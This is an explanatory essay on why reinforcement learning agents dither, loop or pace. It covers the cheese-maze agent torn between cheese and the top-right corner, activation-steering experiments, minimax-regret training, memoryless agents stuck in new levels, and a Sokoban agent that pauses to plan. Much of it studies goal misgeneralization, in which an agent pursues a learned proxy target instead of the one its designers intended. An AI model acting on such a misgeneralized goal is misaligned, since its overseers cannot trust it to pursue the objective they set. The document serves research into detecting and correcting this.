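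The team dropped the fourth distance because its coefficient changed sign depending on which other distances were in the regression. Predictions from the remaining three make a little over a third fewer errors than the simple bet. The agent's choice therefore depends on the situation, though some of it remains unexplained.

These regressions predict whether a run ended at the cheese, which can differ from what the agent chose at the fork. The agent samples its actions, so a longer path gives it more chances to wander off. If it had a 2% chance of wandering off for good at every step, it would complete 82% of ten-step paths but only 55% of thirty-step paths, even if it favored the cheese equally in both. The team checked for this by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to take even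 the first step toward the cheese.

### The straight-line effect

It's odd that straight-line distance should matter. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, and because the mouse can't walk through walls, cheese two squares away may take twenty steps to reach. An agent that chose by discounted reward would ignore straight-line distance. This agent sees the whole maze, so it doesn't need straight-line distance as a rough guide to the number of steps.

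However, straight-line distance has the weakest of the three effects. Its correlation with path length from the decision square to the cheese is 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and in a separate batch of 10,000 runs it didn't lower accuracy at all. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in top-right blocks of different sizes, from 3×3 to 15×15. The straight-line coefficient was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. Path length and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative coefficients in all 13. Each of these regressions used only about 550 mazes, so the results should vary somewhat.

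The cheese's distance from the top-right corner has the strongest effect on whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the agent goes four squares out of its way for the cheese and another in which it doesn't go even two squares out of its way. In the second maze, the cheese is closer to the agent's route but farther from the corner.

### Hiding the cheese and moving it

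An experimenter can test whether the two targets influence the agent separately by removing one of them. Turner's team found a way to remove the cheese's influence inside the network while leaving the cheese in the image.

As the network processes an image, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. About halfway through, there are 32,768 of them, in 128 channels of 16×16. The team ran the network on the starting position of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted the result, which they called the cheese vector, from the activations at every step of a run, the agent ignored the cheese in most mazes and headed toward the top right.

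Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations wrecked the agent's behavior, so subtracting the cheese vector doesn't work just by damaging the network. A vector from one maze works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from registering cheese at that spot. It would also explain why adding the vector has almost no effect, since the network already registers the cheese. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese lead to different behavior.

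Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an edited version in which an open path reached the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared.

The researchers also found eleven channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. To check what these channels encode, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly encode the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

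When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze. This works best near the route to the top right. Turner roughly estimated that edits to about eleven activations succeeded 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Moving the real cheese redirects the agent more reliably than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

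To measure how well an edit works, Mini and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all *t* correct steps along the direct path to a target and take the *t*-th root:

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

In 13×13 mazes this score averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven channels. These are per-step averages, so they are much higher than the chance of walking straight to the target. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.695, the agent would make the whole trip without a wrong or wasted step only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a few detours. This score is the closest published measure of directness, but a low score could mean either that the agent hovered or that it went somewhere else.

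### Shard theory's account

Turner's team built the project around shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several competing influences instead of one objective. Each influence should be strongest in situations like those in which it led to reward. In training, moving toward the cheese led to reward when the cheese was close to the mouse and to the top right. Shard theory therefore predicts that the cheese's influence weakens as either distance grows, which fits the regressions. Turner had proposed testing straight-line distance before the project began.

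Other networks in the series also fit this account. Those trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the 2×2 block around it, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region. With a 3×3 block or larger, going to the corner was no longer enough to earn the reward, and the networks also learned to pursue cheese.

But a reader didn't need shard theory to predict much of this. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted before the results were published, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) asked readers to guess how the network worked. One reader, who had already talked to the team about some of its results, expected the agent to go to the top right in general, but to the cheese when it was within about five squares, measured in a straight line rather than along the path. Another expected a similar distance threshold, and gave only a 0.5% chance that the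 network had a single objective and 99% to something stranger than one objective or several. Both reasoned from what a convolutional network can easily compute. A network that passes information between neighboring positions might well respond more strongly to nearby cheese, whatever its history of rewards.

The agent often stops well short of the corner, sometimes far down the right-hand side of the maze, so "the corner" is also a poor description of its second target. Turner and colleagues first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

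In a later experiment, a researcher put the agent in a 15×15 maze with no inner walls and no cheese. The agent headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner, and in the middle its direction looked arbitrary. Adding cheese changed the agent's behavior nearby but had little effect farther away, and inside the network its effect faded at about four squares along the diagonal. This supports the idea that cheese influences the agent only at short range. It gives less support to the idea that the corner attracts the agent from everywhere, although an empty maze may be a poor test because it is so unlike the training mazes.

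Another researcher found a channel near the network's output that pushes the agent upward. In mazes like those used for training, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. At decision squares in unfamiliar mazes, the agent still went up in about 95% of cases with high activity, but the cheese was usually in another direction. Switching the channel off raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. A channel like this can guide the agent to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. So although the agent behaves as if two influences compete at the fork, the network doesn't fully separate them.

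### Three other readings

The agent might have one fixed objective with unusual terms. Suppose it gets a little value on every turn for being near the top right and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, discounts future value, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the run. It would then collect cheese near the corner, where the detour is short, and skip cheese that is far away. That would explain the two strongest effects in the regressions, but not the effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. The team proposed this example and thought it deserved a fair test, but doubted that it would predict the details.

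The difference between these accounts matters for dithering. An agent that plans accurately for one fixed objective has no reason to turn back halfway through a maze it can see in full, because it learns nothing new on the way. But an agent whose priorities depend on its position might turn back.

A reader of the first study raised another objection, asking why the team called channel 55, one of the cheese channels, part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a false belief would send the agent to the wrong place without any change in its motivation.

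The team replied that the channels have different effects, and that each seems to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Turner added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, and that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing the target of its cheese-seeking. The reader accepted the first point but argued, and Turner agreed, that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent that makes complicated plans.

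The objection seems right about the cheese vector, which the team thinks probably hides the cheese from the agent. But it doesn't undermine the test of competing influences, which only requires the cheese to stop affecting the agent. Whether the agent no longer registers the cheese or no longer pursues it, it still has somewhere else to go.

A third critic suspected that the network was too weak, and that a better learning algorithm or slightly different training would produce an agent that just finds the cheese. The critic offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, would get the cheese in more than 90% of the test mazes. Turner pointed out that the network already reached the cheese nearly every time in training, as did a network with a quarter as many channels. Retraining the network from scratch gave similar behavior. Even the agent trained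 with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 block sometimes went to the corner.

These replies are good evidence that the network has enough capacity for its training task, but they don't show that the conflict would persist under more varied training. The critic suggested scattering the 25 possible cheese positions across the whole maze, and Turner thought this had a good chance of producing an agent that sought cheese more generally.

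### Does the agent change its mind on the way?

The regressions use only where a run ended, so they can't show any turns along the way. The probabilities at the decision square describe only one step, so finding out whether the agent reconsiders requires information about the other squares.

Turner's team placed the mouse on every open square of a maze, recorded the network's action probabilities, and drew an arrow on each square showing the favored direction. Since the agent has no memory and nothing else moves, this map describes how it behaves everywhere in that maze.

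If the agent always takes its most probable action, a run must end at the cheese, come to a standstill, or alternate forever between two neighboring squares. A longer cycle is impossible because the maze has no loops, so the agent would have to turn around at some point. It would then return to the square it had just left, take the same action as before, and come straight back. Dithering would therefore appear on the map as two neighboring squares whose arrows point at each other.

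At a fork between two attractions, one would normally expect the arrows to point away from each other. If the pull of the cheese grows as the agent approaches, each step toward it makes another more likely. The agent's position then preserves its choice, as in the discounted corridor. The hungry and thirsty animal had the opposite problem, because eating weakened the hunger that kept it at the food.

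The agent could oscillate if the cheese's pull depends on straight-line distance. Suppose that pull is 10 divided by the distance, and the corner's pull is a constant 2.2. At the decision square, the cheese is four squares away, so its pull is 2.5 and the agent sets off toward it. If the path first leads away from the cheese to get around a wall, the next square may be five squares from it. The cheese's pull is then 2.0, which is weaker than the corner's, so the agent returns to the decision square and starts toward the cheese again. If the pull depended on path length instead, the same first step would have strengthened it.

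The numbers here are invented, but the team weakly suspected that the agent's priorities shift with its position in a single maze. They also noted that maps of the whole policy can test this, but statistics from decision squares can't. Mazes where the route to the cheese first leads away from it would be a good place to look for this.

Each arrow on such a map shows only the difference between the probabilities of opposite moves, so a square has no arrow if the agent goes left half the time and right half the time, or if it always stands still. Opposing arrows don't necessarily indicate a conflict. In training, the top-right block always contained cheese, so the agent never had to learn what to do there without it. When it ignores the cheese and heads for the top right, it has to stop or move back and forth somewhere. Opposing arrows should count as dithering between two targets only if they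 lie between the fork and a target and disappear when the experimenter removes the cheese.

The maps that Mini and colleagues describe look more like arrows pointing toward different targets. Near the cheese, the agent goes to the cheese, and elsewhere it follows a path toward the top right. A map divided this way can simply mean that the agent would go to different places from different starting squares, and go straight there each time, although the team described the mouse in one map as seeming torn between the cheese and the right side of the maze.

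Nobody in this line of work has reported how often the agent hovers or turns back. Mini and colleagues mention that in some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and the researcher who studied the upward-pushing channel says it very rarely gets stuck somewhere unexpected. Neither gives a rate, and getting stuck may have nothing to do with rival targets. Videos of runs are a poor guide because the agent samples its actions, so it makes some random turns even without indecision.

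One reader of the first study suggested treating a map as a table of the chances of moving from each square to each other square, and multiplying the table by itself to find where the agent ends up spending its time. The same table could give the missing number, the expected count of reversals before the agent reaches either target, without any further runs. For now, the cheese maze is good evidence that more than one learned influence can affect an agent's choice, but there is no comparable evidence that these influences make it dither.

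### An agent that collects keys in order

A 2026 follow-up study used an agent with more targets, trained on the game Heist. The agent walks through a maze and collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network than the cheese agent's, with five convolutional layers, for about 800 million steps.

They then removed the locks and put each key and the gem at the end of a different arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go straight to any of the four, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of runs. They then added the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer. With an offset of +4.8, the agent collected the green key first in 94% of runs, and with −5.8 it went to the red key in 52%. At the most extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing.

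The cheese agent has particular channels that follow the cheese, but the Heist network uses the same channels for all four targets, and their level of activity indicates which target comes next. When the researchers swapped one target for another at the end of a corridor, the activity in a channel rose and fell in almost the same pattern, but at a different level.

Strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent has yet to visit, and they move toward zero as it collects each item. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a run to −0.8 near the end. A positive offset may therefore make an early position look like a later one, with the blue key already gone. The remaining keys are visible in the maze, which helps keep the agent on course. It can tell how far it has got without any memory, and its target normally changes only when it picks something up.

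The explanation is less convincing for negative offsets, because it isn't clear why they should send the agent to the red key. The most effective offsets also push the activations outside their normal range. Setting activations to zero in three of the four arms provides better evidence for the mechanism. Zero is within the normal range, and the agent always went to the remaining arm in the researchers' tests.

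The runs where the agent collected nothing are the ones that might contain dithering. They would include an agent that walked back and forth between two arms until time ran out, but also one that stood still or pushed against a wall, and the researchers don't separate these cases. Offsets between 0 and +4.8 would be more informative, because somewhere in that range the agent must be about equally likely to collect the blue or the green key first. If it still walked straight to one key, the offset would only be changing its choice. Reversals in the middle of the maze would suggest that the two targets were competing at every step.

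### Training that makes the cheese win

If the conflict comes from training on mazes where the cheese is close to the corner, training on different mazes should resolve it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in a similar maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if an agent can go to the corner and still miss the cheese.

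Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. If 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the best possible average, so training does little to correct it. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a maze and the most it could have got there. In a distinguishing maze, the corner-seeking agent gets nothing, so its regret is high. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary that looks for mazes with high regret and gives the agent more of them, and the agent learns to keep its regret low even in those mazes.

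Let *ε* be how far training may fall short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than *ε*, an agent can count as successfully trained under the ordinary objective and still pursue the corner perfectly. By contrast, they prove that an agent within *ε* of the lowest achievable worst-case regret will also be within *ε* of the best possible reward after any shift to other mazes that the adversary could have chosen. They assume that the reward is correct in rare mazes as well as common ones.

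In these experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had been enough. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The best method, whose adversary could edit mazes and was given the highest possible reward in each, still produced cheese-seeking agents when one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

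That method relied on knowing the highest possible reward, which a designer usually won't know. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's past results, the method did less well, and in a harder task with keys and chests, the version that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training. If there were no distinguishing mazes to start with, the methods succeeded only when the adversary could create some by editing.

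The agents in these experiments had a network design similar to the cheese agent's, and they learned to seek the cheese once they had trained on enough of the right mazes. This supports both the critic's expectation that better training would make the agent more single-minded and Turner's reply that the network's capacity was not the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured reward, which doesn't show how often an agent turned back. In one test, they kept a maze's walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The agents succeeded with the cheese in more of these positions as the training method improved or distinguishing mazes became more common. The partly trained agents succeeded in some positions and failed in others. If two influences of nearly equal strength cause hovering, it should be most common near the boundary between those two groups of positions.

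## Agents that get stuck in levels they have not seen

The cheese agent had two targets, but agents also get stuck in mazes that contain only one. In the standard version of the game, the cheese can be anywhere during training, so an agent can't reliably find it by always heading for one corner. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained agents on 200 of these mazes with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The agents reached the cheese in 91% of the training mazes but in only 56% of new ones. A run ends only when the agent reaches the cheese or time runs out, so in the other 44% of new mazes the agent wandered or stood still until the time limit.

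Control failure can explain this, because the agents have no memory and misjudge mazes they haven't seen before.

### Everything is visible, but the agent can't be sure what it means

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. But it will misread some maps in new zoos, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to go from window to window, even though that might look like indecision.

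The robot can see the whole map, but its limited training leaves it unsure how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this problem is general, because a limited set of training levels is compatible with many accounts of how new levels work. In a new level, one of those accounts is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Its situation is therefore the same as in a game where one possible world is secretly chosen at the start of each run and kept until the end. They prove that a policy's expected score in new levels equals its expected score in this game, provided the possible worlds have the right probabilities.

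Tasks with hidden information call for different behavior than fully visible ones. In a fully visible task, some fixed response to each screen is always good enough. When information is hidden, the best policy generally needs memory, because a failed attempt reveals something about which world the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Standard training looks for the best policy in the training levels, where nothing is uncertain, so it gives the agent no incentive to learn to use memory or randomness.

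### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task in which an agent labels pictures of clothing from ten categories. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent either labeled a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until its guesses ran out, which is the permanent loop of a memoryless greedy agent in a single state.

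Suppose the agent is looking at a picture that has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. With one guess, "shirt" is clearly the best answer. With 20 guesses, it matters what the agent does after a mistake:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 2.0 |
| Toss a coin every time | 1.0 |
| Guess "shirt" 90% of the time | 0.9 |
| Guess "shirt" 75% of the time | 0.6 |
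| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.1 |

The last strategy, which rules out labels that have failed, is the best possible, but it requires memory. For an agent without memory and with no limit on guesses, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio three to one, so the agent should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time. Guessing "coat" more often than its 10% chance of being right leads to slightly more wrong guesses when the picture shows a shirt, but far fewer when it shows a coat.

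Ghosh and colleagues compared a DQN agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

The agent that always says "shirt" is stuck because it confidently rates "shirt" far above "coat" and nothing it sees changes after a mistake. The two values are not tied, so widening the action gap would not help. In a maze, the same fault could make an agent enter and leave the same dead end repeatedly.

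### Randomness only where the agent is unsure

Adding some randomness to every decision is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a branching path whose goal is equally likely to be at the far left or far right end. Reaching the wrong end sends the agent back to the start. Suppose there are ten forks in a row. An agent that always turns left succeeds at once if the goal is on the left and never if it is on the right. An agent that chooses at random at every fork has a 1-in-1,024 chance per trip. The best memoryless agent chooses left or right with equal probability at the first fork, where it is uncertain, and then keeps turning the same way, which succeeds on half of its trips. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its chance falls to 19%.

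Ghosh and colleagues proposed LEEP, a method for putting randomness where it is needed. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. For each action, it takes the highest probability any of the four gives, then scales these probabilities to add up to one. If all four give "left" a probability of 0.9, the agent goes left 90% of the time. If three give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives "right" 0.9, it goes each way half the time. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined policy.

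Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels. It did better than PPO on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth. In a later comparison by Zisselman and colleagues, LEEP scored 6.8 out of 10 in the maze game against PPO's 5.8, and 4.4 against 2.5 in Heist, the game with keys and locks. It did much worse than PPO in some games that Ghosh and colleagues had not tried. In Miner, for example, it scored 0.8 against PPO's 8.8. It scored only 1.9 on Miner's training levels, so it had failed to learn the game in the first place.

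### Exploring instead of moving at random

An agent that moves randomly searches a maze slowly because it keeps undoing its own steps. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen in the same run. Exploring carried over to new mazes much better than finding cheese did. The explorer scored 1.7% lower in new mazes than in training mazes, while agents trained to find the cheese scored 38.8% lower.

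Their full agent, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten policies trained to find the cheese. In the maze game, it takes an action if at least six of the ten agree on it, and otherwise lets the explorer move. The table gives success rates after training on 200 mazes:

| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91% | 56% |
| PPO with memory | 95% | 54% |
| Ensemble, random action when it disagrees | 93% | 62% |
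| LEEP | 94% | 66% |
| ExpGen | 96% | 82% |

Combining two controllers can itself create a loop. The explorer may move the agent to a square where the ten policies agree on going straight back. ExpGen avoids this by keeping the explorer in control for a random number of steps, a form of persistence much like the switching margin of the hungry and thirsty animal.

The success of ensembles doesn't prove that hidden uncertainty is the problem. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained one agent, copied its behavior into several new networks and averaged their outputs. The averaged policy did better in new situations than the original agent. They argue that averaging makes the response more consistent across changes that shouldn't matter, such as rotating the whole scene. This effect may explain some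 of LEEP's gains.

The comparison between random and trained exploration is better evidence for Ghosh and colleagues' account. Both agents use an ensemble. When its members disagree, one agent explores randomly and succeeds in 62% of new mazes, while the other uses trained exploration and succeeds in 82%. The difference must come mainly from how well the agent searches when it doesn't know where to go.

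### Looping with a record of the past

If missing memory causes loops, an agent with a good record of its past should escape them. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sees its last 50 steps and can look up similar stretches of earlier episodes. One test was Dark-Room, an empty 10×10 grid with a single invisible goal, where the agent observes only its own coordinates. The goal stays in the same place for 40 episodes of 100 steps each, so the agent should search the room once and then go straight to the goal every time.

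The agent usually learned to do this, and by the last episodes its average score was close to the best possible. But in some failed episodes it looped. In one, it walked back and forth between squares (0, 2) and (0, 4), and in another between the neighboring squares (3, 9) and (4, 9). Both loops lasted until the episode ended. Schmied and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how common such loops were.

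Forgetting can't explain the loops, because the agent's record of its last 50 steps included many repetitions of the same trip. Schmied and colleagues blame the way they trained it. The agent learned to predict the next action in recordings of other agents, some of them still learning, and this doesn't teach it which actions are worth taking. In a recording, an agent's recent actions are good evidence of what it will do next. When the trained agent acts for itself, the recent actions are its own, so each trip back and forth can make another more likely, which may have kept the loops going.

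The store of earlier episodes has a similar weakness. The agent ranks each past experience by its similarity to the present situation and by its episode's total reward. Until the agent finds the goal, every episode has a total reward of zero, so the ranking depends only on similarity and may put an earlier failure first. The agent doesn't always repeat that failure. In one case that Schmied and colleagues examined, it looked up an unsuccessful route and took a different one.

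They also tested the agent on Procgen games, where it could play the same level 30 times. It scored better on average than the methods they compared it with, but neither the agent nor those methods improved from one attempt to the next. A likely reason is that the screen shows nearly everything an agent needs in these games, so it has little need to learn from earlier attempts during training. Ghosh and colleagues' argument implies that it does need this ability in unfamiliar levels.

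### Memory helps if training teaches the agent to use it

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that memory can, in principle, deal with every kind of hidden information. But an agent may use its memory for something else. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see neither the walls nor the goal. It succeeded in 85% of the training mazes but did no better than an untrained agent in new ones, because it had memorized the routes through the training mazes. Adding memory to PPO didn't help in the ordinary maze game either.

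In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) later trained two agents to copy people playing the maze game. The agents had the same network and the same kind of memory, but they learned from different players. One agent copied players who saw the whole maze and took 29 steps on average. The other copied players who saw only the area around them, so they had to explore, and took 52. Both agents saw the whole maze in the recordings. The agent that copied the explorers did better in new mazes. The other agent still did poorly there after training on more than twice as many demonstrations.

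The effect was larger on a real robot that had to push pegs into matching holes. The researchers trained it on a square and a star, then tested it on a plus sign and an ellipse. When the demonstrators could see the hole, the robot succeeded with the new shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts. When software hid the hole's shape, the demonstrators had to feel their way in, which can teach a robot to adjust and try again after a wrong first guess. The robot trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts.

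Newer systems also benefit from memory designed for the task. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes SimplEvo, which gives an AI model controlling a robot a working memory and lessons from earlier episodes. On 15 tasks, its success rate was 83.1% in familiar layouts and 87.5% in new ones, while versions based on GPT-6-Astra without working memory lost between 2.8 and 10.7 points in new layouts. These figures measure success rather than looping. Storing past actions is often not enough to prevent loops. *DeLoop* (2026) found that language-model agents with a list of their actions had a loop rate of 62.7%, which fell to 11.3% after training on their own repetitions.

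### Does randomizing only hide the fault?

One objection is that randomness hides an error without correcting it. The guessing agent still mistakes coats for shirts, and a better classifier would not need a second guess. Randomness can also be dangerous where a wrong action does permanent damage, and Zisselman and colleagues accept that agents should limit their exploration there.

The objection is correct that randomness adds no knowledge. But some mistakes are unavoidable after limited training, and a policy should be judged partly by what happens after it makes one. For an agent without memory, the square-root rule is the best response to uncertainty rather than a way of disguising it. The objection is stronger against an agent that could use memory, because randomness is a poor substitute for it. In the clothing example, the best random strategy makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared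 with 0.1 for elimination, which requires memory.

However, sampling can hide a fault from researchers, because an agent that would loop forever under greedy choice may only look slow. Running the agent both ways in the same levels would reveal the loop. If sampling gets the agent out, its value estimates can then help show whether the cause was a tie between values or a confident mistake like the guessing agent's.

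### What a loop near two targets can show

Dark-Room had one goal, which the looping agent couldn't see. If someone had placed cheese on one side of the agent and a coin on the other, its loop would have looked like indecision between them. A loop between two targets is therefore not evidence of two goals if the same loop appears with one target or none.

If the loop stops when a researcher removes a target, that is evidence, but not proof, that competing targets caused it. Removing the target also changes the screen, and the agent may handle the new screen better. The researcher could check for this by replacing the target with an irrelevant object of similar size and color.

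If adding memory ends the loop, control failure is a likely cause. If the loop continues, control failure isn't ruled out, because the agent may never have learned to use the memory, as in Dark-Room.

Training on more levels could separate the explanations better, as long as the new levels are like the old ones. For the cheese agent, that would mean many more mazes with the cheese still near the top-right corner. Loops caused by unfamiliar layouts should then become rarer, while loops caused by a conflict between the cheese and the corner should persist, because these mazes still wouldn't teach the agent which of the two to prefer.

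## The Sokoban agent that paces before it moves

The Dark-Room agent walked back and forth until its time ran out, even though it had a record of its own steps. An agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban walks in circles, but it often stops after one and then solves the puzzle.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares by walking into them. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable dozens of moves before the player notices.

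Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It can move in four directions but has no action for waiting.

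The agent's network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next. At each step it runs through three layers three times before choosing a move, and if that isn't enough, it can continue the same calculation at the next step. After two billion training steps, the agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder "medium" set.

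### Time to think

Guez and colleagues noticed that such an agent plays better if researchers hold it in place at the start while its network keeps running. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment. With six of these forced thinking steps, their agent solved a net extra 4.7% of the medium levels, newly solving 6.9% and newly failing 2.2%.

The extra time helped most in levels with long solutions and in levels with a tempting early move. In levels the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one level, it first moved box C one square, then permanently blocked box B while pushing box A to its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed A first, which left room for the other two.

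The agent needed 128 thinking steps for one much larger level, which it could play only after the researchers replaced the last part of its network. But more thinking doesn't always help, since the agent solved another level with up to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

### Circles at the start of a level

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its square without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that these cycles gave the agent more time to compute, as forced waiting does. They recorded 13,702 cycles in the medium levels, merging any that overlapped.

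Most of the cycles began in the first five steps, when the agent has had the least time to plan. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

The researchers then replaced individual cycles by holding the agent still for *N* steps whenever it was about to start a cycle of *N* steps. In 82.4% of cases, it then made no cycle during the next *N* steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following exactly the path it would have taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a solution in the training levels. So the agent mostly needs the extra time rather than the movement.

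Taufeeque and colleagues also report that after 98.8% of completed cycles, the agent went without another cycle for at least as long as the last one had taken. This is weaker evidence, because they merge overlapping cycles, so several laps of the same circle count as one long cycle.

### Reading the plan inside the network

If pacing gives the agent time to plan, its plan should improve while it paces. Researchers can check this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from a network's internal activations.

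Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on another DRC agent of the same depth. For every square, one probe predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction, and another predicted where the agent would walk. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first showed a direct route, then a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. In others, a box's route switched to a different target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

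A probe can predict behavior from activations that don't cause it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box a short or a long way. They added the probe's weights to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases. The network therefore uses these plans to choose its moves.

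In the pacing study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a box probe to compare steps inside cycles with steps at similar times in levels without a cycle. The plan's F1 score, which penalizes both false and missed predictions, rose by 1.40% per step during cycles and by 0.84% in the comparison steps, so the plan improves faster than usual while the agent paces. Part of the difference may arise because the agent paces when its plan is poor and the plan has more room to improve. The score also measures agreement with what the agent later does, so a bad plan that the agent carries out would score well.

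### Why planning takes time

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of what the network does with the extra steps. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

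Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Each filter covers only 3×3 squares, so a path can grow by only one square each time the network applies a layer. Connecting distant boxes and targets therefore takes more steps. When a path runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along it and erases it, which lets another path grow instead.

A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' forum post about the agent, had asked whether the network used the extra time to plan or just to analyze the current position more deeply, as a feedforward network with more layers would. The path channels are good evidence for planning, although pacing could give the network time for either.

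The network also has a mechanism for choosing between equal routes. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first with similar strength, but within about two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. This is the cross-inhibition Minsky recommended for the hungry and thirsty animal. Nobody designed it into the network, and it emerged after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

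### Does the agent pace in order to think?

The agent can still dither over its own route. In the pacing study, the researchers built a level with one box next to its target and two equally good routes to the box. The agent took three steps to the right, came back, and went left. When the researchers marked either route in the agent's activations at the first step, it took that route without turning back.

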